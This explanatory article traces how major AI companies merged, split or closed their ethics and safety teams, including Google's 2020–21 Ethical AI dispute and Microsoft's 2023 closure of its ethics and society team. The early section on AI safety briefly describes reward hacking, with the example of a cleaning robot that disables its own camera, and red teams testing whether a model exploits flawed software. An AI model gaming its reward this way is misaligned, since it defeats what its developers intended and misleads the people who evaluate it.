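# How AI companies have merged, split and dismantled their ethics and safety teams

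## What do ethics, responsibility and alignment teams do inside an AI company?

Large AI developers employ people to study and limit the harm that their own systems do. The companies usually call this work "responsible AI", and it covers written principles, project reviews, software tools and research. The staff come mainly from two traditions, AI ethics and AI safety, which developed separately and disagree about which harms to address first. Since 2020, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Twitter, OpenAI and Anthropic have between them dismissed such staff, merged their teams, moved them to other departments and closed some teams. Some of these changes put ethics and safety staff in the same unit, and the main question about those changes is whether the two groups worked together or whether one or both lost their independent influence.

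### The two traditions

AI ethics covers the harms that AI causes now, such as biased decisions, effects on workers and loss of privacy, and who bears them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Its researchers often combine computer science with sociology, law or philosophy. In a typical study, they measure whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, look for the cause in the data, and consider who should be held responsible. Many doubt that a technical correction is enough. They argue that a model trained on the records of an unequal society will repeat the inequality on a larger scale, so they also want affected people to take part in design and regulators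 to have a say.

AI safety is work to prevent accidents, dangerous misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable systems. Roytburg and Miller begin its history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a machine far more intelligent than people might threaten human survival. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, turned the worry into engineering tasks. One task is to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own camera. Safety researchers mostly train in machine learning or mathematics. They attack models to find failures, build tests for dangerous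 abilities, and study the computations inside a model, a field known as interpretability. Alignment is the part of safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend, and ethics researchers tend to ask which developers and users those are.

Ethics and safety researchers both want to know why a model gave the answer it did, and to make sure people can supervise it. But more than four-fifths of the co-authorship links that Roytburg and Miller counted stay within one tradition. They attribute this distance to two complaints. Critics of safety research say it spends money and attention on speculative catastrophes while marginalised people suffer real harm today. Critics of ethics research say it often ends in demands, for justice or inclusion, that an engineer cannot translate into a change to a model. Neither complaint denies that the other side's problem exists. The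 disagreement is about priority, which inside a company means posts and computing time.

Companies began hiring from both traditions in the late 2010s for somewhat different reasons. Ethics hiring followed public embarrassment. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The least accurate misjudged 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misjudged more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That same year, Google published a set of AI principles after thousands of its employees protested against its work on military drone footage. Companies then needed people to apply such principles to products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes the profession that grew up around this work and notes that some critics regarded it as "ethics-washing", a show of concern with little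 effect on what companies build. Safety hiring owed more to the founders of particular laboratories. Some founders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed that succeeding in their goal of building general-purpose AI could be catastrophic, and the companies recruited researchers who shared that concern.

### Five kinds of unit

Team names vary between companies and change often, so it is easier to classify the teams by their work.

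Some of these teams do research. At Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, a societal-impacts team studies how AI affects its users, work, politics and society. The team has collected the hopes and fears of nearly 81,000 Claude users and analysed millions of interactions to see how much freedom people give AI agents, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. A researcher there might spend a day sorting interview answers by theme, notice that some people have stopped checking the model's advice, and draft a test for whether the model encourages this. Anthropic says such findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. The company's *Research* page also lists alignment and interpretability teams, which do safety research.

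A review team assesses other people's projects against company rules before launch. If a product group wants a language model to summarise patients' notes for doctors, for example, the reviewer might read its description of the system, ask what happens if a summary leaves out an allergy, and return the project with conditions. According to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), such reviews covered every flagship model that the company added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service, and a separate team advised staff on higher-risk uses, with health care and the sciences as growth areas. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that Microsoft has also said it declined to build some applications. This is the company's own account, but a review should sometimes lead to a refusal. A single check before release suits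 some products better than others. By September 2026, IT Brief UK reported, Microsoft was arguing that AI agents need oversight throughout their life, because their risks can change as they deal with users and other systems.

A central policy office writes the rules that reviewers apply. Its staff are often lawyers and policy specialists, who might compare a new law on chatbots with the company's internal standard or ask engineers whether a proposed rule would work in practice. Microsoft reports that when it rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, it reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws and drew on over 80 employees from more than 30 teams. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also decides which uses of the technology the company restricts.

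Embedded staff work inside a research or product team and report to its managers. For example, an engineer in a speech-recognition group might find that the software mishears one regional accent twice as often as another. She wants two more weeks to collect recordings, but the product manager wants to ship on Friday. She knows the system better than any outside reviewer could and hears about problems early, but she can only try to persuade the manager. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on AI ethics in American companies and found that arguments based on regulation and product quality were most likely to succeed in such negotiations.

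A team that evaluates dangerous capabilities tries to find out the worst a model can do. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems as the group's concerns. A red team plays the attacker. A member might put an unreleased model in a sealed test environment with flawed software, count how often the model finds and exploits the flaw, and send the figures to whoever decides on release.

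In practice, teams mix these functions. Google's AI responsibility team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The tests are safety work and the studies are closer to ethics, so reorganising the team affects both.

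### What decides a unit's power

Two teams with the same tasks can differ greatly in influence, depending largely on whom they report to. An objection to a model first reaches the team's own manager, who has her own targets. A head of research is close to the models but is also responsible for progress in building them. A head of policy has no model to ship, but is further from the engineers and must consider the company's relations with governments. The industry evidently has no settled view of where such a team belongs, since two companies made opposite choices in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Google decided to move its responsibility team of about 90 people from its research laboratory to global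 affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy; DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

A unit also has more influence if it can delay a launch. Most of the ethics workers in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had no authority over products. Some companies have made company-level commitments. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which AI developers describe their safeguards, Microsoft undertakes to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Such a pledge binds the company but leaves open which employee may invoke it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Developers of the most advanced models can follow its voluntary safety chapter to meet obligations under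 the EU's AI Act, as the chapter's drafters explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under the code, a developer chooses how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer then cannot loosen the limit just before a release. This helps a review team, which can hold colleagues to a threshold they accepted before the deadline was near.

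Whoever sets a team's budget decides how many people it can hire and how much computing time it gets. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing time, which the teams that train and sell those models also want. A company can therefore weaken a team by limiting its budget, without announcing anything. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff depend heavily on the support of leaders, so a team with only one sympathetic executive is vulnerable when that person leaves. The EU code asks developers to give appropriate resources to the people responsible for risk.

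These teams also need access to models and data, for example to test a model before its release. When Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, a unit for research on AI's effects on society, it advertised that the institute would have "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Blueprint for Free Speech reported that some members of Google's responsibility team feared they might no longer know which questions to ask if they worked away from the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models.

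A team can have some of these sources of power and lack others. A researcher who works alongside the model developers can follow a model's development closely, but she may depend on those developers for her next promotion. A policy office can be independent of the developers and still not learn of a model until a week before launch.

### Merger, split, dismantling, absorption and cooperation

A company merges its ethics or safety teams when it puts previously separate teams under one leader or in one unit. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* dates one such merger to 11 March 2026, when Anthropic brought its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams together in the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, one of its founders. Sometimes the teams merge as part of a larger reorganisation. On 20 April 2023 Google combined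 two entire research organisations, Google Brain and DeepMind, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave faster progress in AI as a reason, Fortune (2023) reported. Google also said that the new unit, Google DeepMind, would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". A year later it moved its research division's responsible-AI teams there too, to be closer to where the models are built, as it explained in *Building for our AI future*.

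In a split, a company divides one team's people or duties among several existing units, without necessarily cutting jobs. According to the news report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Google split its Responsible Innovation team, a review team of about 30 people, in January 2024. About nine in ten members moved to the trust and safety department, and apparently nobody lost a job. A company dismantles a team when it ends the team as a unit, whether it dismisses the members or gives them other work. A split that leaves nothing of the original team is therefore also a dismantling.

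"Merged", "split" and "dismantled" describe changes to an organisation chart, while "absorption" and "cooperation" describe what happens to the work afterwards. A group has been absorbed if, after a merger or a split, its own agenda, methods or authority no longer shape decisions. Ethics staff and safety staff cooperate when they work jointly, each group keeps its own agenda, and both affect the result.

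A company might merge its ethics group with its alignment group and ask the new unit to assess a chatbot for teenagers. If the alignment side had absorbed the ethics side, one would expect the ethics researchers' questions about whom the product harms to be reduced to a line in a safety benchmark. Their interviews with young users would stop, their senior people would leave, and alignment specialists would fill the posts. No one could name a launch that an ethics objection had changed since the merger. If the two groups were cooperating, they would design tests and write studies together, and each would have money to spend on its own questions. There would be a record of decisions that changed because of one group or the other. One would also expect some open quarrels. A product or policy department can also absorb both groups.

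The groups may also share a manager and little else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call this "compartmentalized coexistence": one side handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact. They add that either side may then use the other's vocabulary as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. They contrast this coexistence with "critical bridging", which includes structured disagreement and jointly designed problems and evaluations, and is close to cooperation as defined here. They were writing about research communities, but the warning also applies to company departments, where a joint name or a policy document that mentions both bias and catastrophe is weak evidence of cooperation.

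Names can also mislead when a team's name disappears but its work continues. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, and OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, shows that the two sides hardly differ over the arrangement itself. Separate senior staff now take charge of subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says that they all report to its head of safety. Constantin objects that no single team any longer has an overall view of the risks, and that this could be a loss even if every individual test continued as before. Conversely, a review board can keep its name and monthly meeting after managers have begun to set launch dates without waiting for its advice. This is an example of what sociologists call decoupling, a lasting gap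 between an organisation's stated policy and its practice. Tracking people, their duties and their authority is therefore more reliable than tracking team names, though it takes longer.

### Timeline of the main reorganisations

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google | Timnit Gebru, co-leader of the Ethical AI team, leaves in a disputed dismissal |
| February 2021 | Google | Puts its responsible-AI researchers under Marian Croak; fires Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-leader |
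| September 2022 | Meta | Disbands its Responsible Innovation team |
| November 2022 | Twitter | Lays off most of its machine-learning ethics team |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Press reports that it has closed its Ethics and Society team |
| April 2023 | Google | Merges Google Brain and DeepMind |
| November 2023 | Meta | Splits up its Responsible AI team |
| January 2024 | Google | Splits its Responsible Innovation team |
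| April 2024 | Google | Moves the research division's responsible-AI teams to Google DeepMind |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolves its Superalignment team |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolves its AGI Readiness team |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disbands its Mission Alignment team |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Merges three research teams into the Anthropic Institute |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Puts safety and research under one vice president |
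| End of July 2026 | OpenAI | Divides Preparedness work by subject; denies having disbanded the team |
| September 2026 | Google | Moves its AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs |

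## What happened to Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021?

Between December 2020 and April 2021, Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders and the manager above them. Timnit Gebru left first. She says she was fired, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, eleven weeks later, and their manager, Samy Bengio, resigned in April. The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google had moved the team into a new unit with nine others. Although the merger and the departures happened close together, they had different causes and effects.

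### A small team and a new review

Mitchell founded the team in 2017, the year after she joined Google from Microsoft, The National (2021) reported, and Gebru became co-leader in 2018. The team of about a dozen people developed model cards, short documents that explain what a model does and what its limits are, and methods for companies to audit their algorithms internally. It hired its first sociologists in 2020, according to VentureBeat. The team's output was research, so its influence depended a good deal on what it could publish. Its leaders reported to Bengio, a research manager in Google Brain. Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president, and Jeff Dean ran the AI division.

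Google already checked its scientists' papers before they went to outside publishers, for example to protect trade secrets. In 2020 it added a second check for "sensitive topics". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation, reported that researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they studied subjects such as face analysis, bias in Google's own services, or the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. For at least three papers, officials asked the researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing one of these, on systems that recommend content, told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding the real problems. Their draft had warned that such systems could promote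 disinformation and unfair results. The published version instead states that the systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and it omits a reference to YouTube. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this second check, so the new rule explains why Google's researchers were already uneasy but may not explain how the dispute over her paper began.

### What the paper argued

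The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, surveyed the risks of large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of text. Five of its seven authors worked at Google, including Gebru and Mitchell. The other two were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her colleague Angelina McMillan-Major. The group submitted it in October 2020 to a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Google had a direct interest in the subject because its search engine used BERT, one of its own language models.

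*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, begins with the energy used to train language models. They cite an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They then ask who is harmed and who benefits, pointing out that people in the Maldives may lose their land to rising seas while nobody is building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

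The longest argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns training data. Even a huge collection of web pages doesn't represent everyone equally, because some people write far more of the web than others. One early model learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. One common filter discards any page that contains a word from a list of about 400, mostly sexual terms, so it also discards pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other. Nobody can check a collection of this size by hand. "Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers gather only as much text as they have the budget to document.

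"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that researchers were putting great effort into raising models' scores on language tests, though higher scores did not show that the models understood anything. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Because the models write fluently, the paper warns, readers assume that someone meant what they read. It cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It recommends weighing the costs before building a model and looking for lines of research other than ever larger models.

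### Google's objections

Dean explained the company's position in an email to staff on 3 December 2020, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He said the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it was approved and submitted before reviewers could respond. By his account, the reviewers later judged that it ignored too much relevant research. They found that it discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later work that had made them much more efficient, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent methods of reducing it. Dean's email raised no objection to the paper's argument about meaning.

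Gebru had described the same weeks differently in an email to colleagues. She said that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment, and that in two months the policy staff had only asked her for updates. Her account does not quite contradict Dean's, because telling one department about a paper early is not the same as formally submitting it to reviewers. But other people at Google doubted that the company normally enforced its rules this way. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

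The scholarly objection had some merit, though less than Dean's email suggested. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft from Bender and counted 128 references, some of them to work on making models smaller and on measuring their bias. The authors knew of these efforts and thought them insufficient. In February 2021 Dean made a more specific criticism, telling a staff meeting that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures, according to BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Gebru defended the citation. If Dean was right, a reviewer had good reason to ask for a correction. But authors can make such a correction in an afternoon, and Bender said she was open to adding references. Google instead told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and Dean's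 objections do not explain why revision was not enough.

### Did Gebru resign?

According to Gebru, a week before her holiday, a meeting with no stated subject appeared in her calendar about two and a half hours before it began. At the meeting, Kacholia told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. Google eventually offered to have her manager read to her from a confidential document, but didn't tell her who had written it. She answered the criticisms in writing and said she received only a second order to retract the paper.

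She then sent two emails. The first went to her superiors. According to Dean, she wrote that she would leave and "work on an end date" unless they met certain conditions, which included naming everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. In the second, to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because no executive answered for the results, and accused Google of silencing marginalised people. On 2 December she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. It had closed her email account while she was still on holiday.

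Google says that it accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru says that it fired her, and that she had asked only to discuss a last day after her return. They disagree less about the facts than about what to call them. Gebru had offered to leave under certain conditions, on a date still to be settled. Google told Reuters that it accepted the resignation and expedited it, so the company chose the day. It also reportedly told her that the second email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. An employer doesn't need such a reason to accept a resignation, so "fired" is the more natural word for what happened on 2 December, even though Gebru had herself raised the possibility of leaving.

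Her direct manager had no part in it. Bengio wrote on Facebook that he was stunned, and that nobody had consulted him.

### The team's demands and Mitchell's dismissal

Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed an open letter of protest. On 9 December Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had caused and promised to examine how the company had handled it. A week later the Ethical AI team sent him its own demands. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that the team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior post, remove Kacholia from the team's management chain and commit publicly to academic integrity. The team also asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru. It wrote that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests".

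In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that she had been running automated scripts through her messages to find examples of discrimination against Gebru. In Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021), Google said instead that an account had copied thousands of files out of the company and shared them with several outside accounts. Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, whose *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) called her suspension and Gebru's dismissal together an attack on people trying to make Google's technology more ethical.

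Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, after a five-week suspension, for "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies. It said the files included confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

Google's and Mitchell's accounts also overlap. Google accused Mitchell of moving files out of the company, and she gave a reason for what she had done. Someone who collects evidence against her employer may well break its security rules, and the employer may enforce those rules more eagerly because she is a critic. Judging how far each was true here would require seeing the files and knowing how Google had treated other employees who did the same. Google's public statement describes the files only in general terms and does not mention other cases.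 Mitchell's case is weaker evidence about the freedom to publish than Gebru's, because it was a dispute about conduct that arose from Gebru's dispute about research.

### The merger under Marian Croak

On 18 February, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Croak had helped to develop internet calling and was at the time responsible for keeping Google's services running. She took over ten teams. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported that these included Ethical AI and several groups that worked on fairness in machine learning, computer vision, language software and products. Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021) adds teams for accessibility, social good and fairness in health algorithms. None of these descriptions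 mentions a group that worked on alignment or loss of control. The merger therefore combined teams working on ethics and related subjects, and could not by itself bring ethics and safety researchers together.

Several members of the Ethical AI team learned of the change from a Bloomberg report the evening before. One complained of being "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*. Gebru said she had admired Croak and confided in her, and that it hurt to see her lend legitimacy to what Dean had done.

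In *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), an interview that Google published the same day, Croak talked about conflict in the field. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked, and said she would like people to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way". She compared the task to her earlier work on internet calls, when she had to bring together fast-moving internet engineers and more methodical colleagues. They fought at first but later built a system that carried billions of calls. The comparison is a fair argument for patience between colleagues who want the same product, but it fits the Ethical AI team less well. The team's quarrel was with executives who had the power to withdraw its papers, and more diplomacy among researchers would not have changed that.

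The reorganisation removed Kacholia from the team's chain of management, which met one of the December demands. It also removed Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell had regarded as an ally. Alex Hanna, a member of the team, said that the reorganisation had pushed Bengio out, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021). Croak gave staff a different reason, that Google wanted a manager who could concentrate on the subject, which had been only a small part of Bengio's job. The team still answered to Dean, who had made the final decision on the paper with Kacholia, and there was now one fewer level of management between him and the team.

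Dean told staff that he had not meant the reorganisation to punish anyone. Google announced no job cuts with the merger, and a company with ten teams working on related subjects might well have put them under one person even without a controversy. But the dismissals removed two people who had publicly criticised their employer, and would have done so whether or not the teams merged. The merger also gave the Ethical AI team a new manager when it had no leaders left to speak for it.

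Bengio resigned on 6 April, after about 14 years at Google. His farewell message mentioned "other exciting opportunities" but neither firing. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the firings had influenced him. At least two engineers had already resigned in protest. His case closely fits Ahlawat and colleagues' finding that ethics staff depend on sympathetic leaders, since in four months the team had lost everyone in its direct management who had openly defended it.

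### What Google promised

Google announced most of its reforms on 19 February, the day it dismissed Mitchell. Pichai told employees that senior executives' performance reviews would depend partly on diversity goals, and that the company would double its employee retention staff. In the same message Dean apologised for his handling of Gebru's exit, though not to Gebru directly, and promised a single review process for papers with a named person responsible for each step, according to NDTV. At the staff meeting that day, managers added that a consulting firm would assess racial equity in the AI division. They also described a questionnaire that would sort papers by risk, so that most could avoid extra vetting, and promised to introduce it everywhere by the end of June. In May Croak said Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, but gave no date.

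Some teams were already trying out the questionnaire in February. The reports of early 2021 show that Google promised the assessment, the executives' reviews and the additional personnel staff, but not whether it kept those promises. There is better evidence about the headcount promise. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) says that Croak's centre and a separate review team, Responsible Innovation, had more than 200 people between them in March 2022. If Responsible Innovation already had the 30 or so members it had when Google split it up in 2024, Croak's centre had at least 170 or so, which is well above the hundred implied by her announcement but possibly still short of the target. Google may have counted different people on the two occasions.

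Hiring more staff would not have settled the original complaint. Dylan Baker, an engineer who worked on ethical AI at Google, told Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) that hiring under these conditions was "nothing but posturing", because executives would still block or dismiss people who threatened them. Dean promised clearer steps in the new review process, but he did not promise that the ethics team could publish criticism of technology that Google's products relied on.

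### How free was the research?

Google allowed a great deal of critical work. Its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, Dean said, and it had approved dozens by Gebru and her Google co-authors. Its researchers also showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, an unwelcome finding for a company that trains such models. Google published the paper, but its lawyers edited it first. In an email to hundreds of colleagues, the co-author Nicholas Carlini said that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google's technology and the finding about copyright. He called the edits "deeply insidious". Google replied that it had no objection to the topic and had corrected legal terms that the authors used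 inaccurately. That might explain the removal of a word such as "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it doesn't explain the change to "concerns" well.

Google's researchers could therefore study most harms, but they had less freedom to describe them plainly or connect them to Google. The restriction also applied to work outside the ethics tradition. The paper whose authors had to strike a positive tone was about aligning recommendation systems with human values, a subject closer to alignment research. A safety researcher with an unwelcome result would have faced review by the same lawyers.

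The rules were also hard to predict. Dean himself told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". Researchers who cannot tell which conclusions will cause trouble may choose safer questions, and Bender feared that Gebru's departure would have this effect on others. Nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write, and the known cases are those in which somebody complained, so how often researchers gave way quietly is largely unknown.

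Google could not stop the paper's publication. The conference accepted it nine days after Gebru left, and it appeared in March 2021 under four names, with a note that an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove theirs. Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper came out largely because two of its authors worked at a university. If all seven had been Google employees, the order to retract it would probably have prevented publication.

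## What did Microsoft, Meta and Twitter dismantle, and what did they keep?

Microsoft, Meta and Twitter closed ethics teams between September 2022 and November 2023, while technology companies were cutting jobs and, from late 2022, hurrying to release generative AI. None of the three had a public quarrel with its team comparable to Google's, which began with a research paper. Microsoft closed the team that helped designers apply its rules, but kept the office that writes them and added staff to test and review products. Meta moved many of its ethics specialists to other departments and later automated much of its product review. Twitter kept almost nobody from its team. Any ethics staff the three companies reassigned went mainly to product departments, and none of the companies combined its ethics staff with an alignment group in one unit.

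### What Microsoft's team did

Microsoft's ethics and society team belonged to the division that builds the company's AI products. It was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft also had written AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, and a separate Office of Responsible AI to turn them into policy. But a former employee told Platformer that people would look at the principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where there were none.

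One of its tools was a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which players wrote imaginary reviews of a product from the point of view of people it might affect. Someone working on speech recognition, for example, might have to write a one-star review as a customer with a stammer. The game was meant to get designers to discuss possible harm while the design was still easy to change. A review team usually sees a product after its developers have made most of their choices.

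### Why Microsoft broke up the team

In a reorganisation in October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others to jobs elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, according to a recording obtained by Platformer. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones that followed, to customers as fast as possible. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and hoped to use its models to compete with Google. Microsoft later told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

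One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about the company's effects on society and that the negative effects were significant. He declined because "the pressures remain the same". He said that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, but that product teams would do more of the work and the central group would give up some of its responsibilities.

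The remaining members struggled to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. One of them said the decision left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed the business and the public to risk.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave the company's explanation in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (May 2023). She described the 2022 transfers as a way to bring specialist knowledge into user research and design teams. She wrote that Microsoft had also invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI service, and that it closed the rest of the ethics and society team because of what it had learned about getting responsible practices adopted across the company. In her view, no single team or discipline could have met Microsoft's aims.

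Crampton's explanation is compatible with Montgomery's, since a company can spread its specialists among product teams both to improve the products and to release them sooner. But Montgomery's account is better evidence of why Microsoft acted when it did, because he was speaking privately to the people affected when he gave speed as the reason. Crampton, who didn't mention speed, was writing for the public after two months of criticism. Montgomery's account doesn't show whether the new arrangement could work, which depended on whether the transferred specialists' new managers gave them time for their old work.

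### The warning about the image generator

The team's best-documented late work concerned Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 testers gave it prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. In a memo that Platformer quoted, the team wrote that the results were almost impossible to tell apart from the artist's own works. It warned that artists would complain and that the tool could damage both their brands and Microsoft's. It also thought that few artists had agreed to let developers train AI on their work, and objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they generated.

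The memo suggested several remedies, including blocking users from entering the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that offered an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the same month it reduced the team to seven people. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before the launch to address the memo's concerns. These statements may both be true if Microsoft made other changes instead.

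The team had identified a real dispute. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a competing image generator, and accused it of improperly training on more than 12 million of its pictures. To persuade the company, the ethics staff wrote a good deal in their memo about damage to Microsoft's brand, a business argument that managers could take seriously even if they cared little about artists. But the managers also had a business reason to launch early, and by the employees' account it outweighed the team's main proposals.

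### What Microsoft kept

The most important unit that survived was the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019. It writes the company's rules and leads reviews of what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) defines these as uses of AI that could greatly affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get health care first would qualify.

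Microsoft also kept Aether, a research and advisory committee on responsible AI that it founded in 2017, and its AI Red Team, which dates from 2018. Its product divisions have a network of "responsible AI champions", employees who help colleagues follow the company's rules. According to Microsoft, there were more than 140 at the end of 2023, including over 50 who had joined that year.

A Responsible AI Council of senior executives oversees this structure. Its leaders are Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery had described as demanding speed. Objections from responsible-AI staff can therefore reach someone who could delay a launch but also sets the company's AI plans.

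### More staff, but a missing function

Microsoft said its investment in responsible AI was growing even as it closed the ethics and society team, and its staffing figures support this. In May 2023 Crampton counted nearly 350 people who worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By the end of the year Microsoft had more than 400, more than half of them full time. The full-time staff had therefore grown by more than 70, far more than the seven jobs lost when the team closed.

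Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the added people included existing employees as well as new hires, so some of the growth came from giving people new duties. In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, counted part-time staff as fractions and assumed the team was equivalent to 300 full-time employees. It estimated that they made up at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. This estimate is rough because it relies on a guess about part-time hours and an outside count of AI employees. More importantly, the group pointed out that Microsoft's account of its responsible-AI research included ordinary product studies, such as research on when programmers find an AI's code suggestions useful, so a headcount cannot show how much of the work is about preventing harm.

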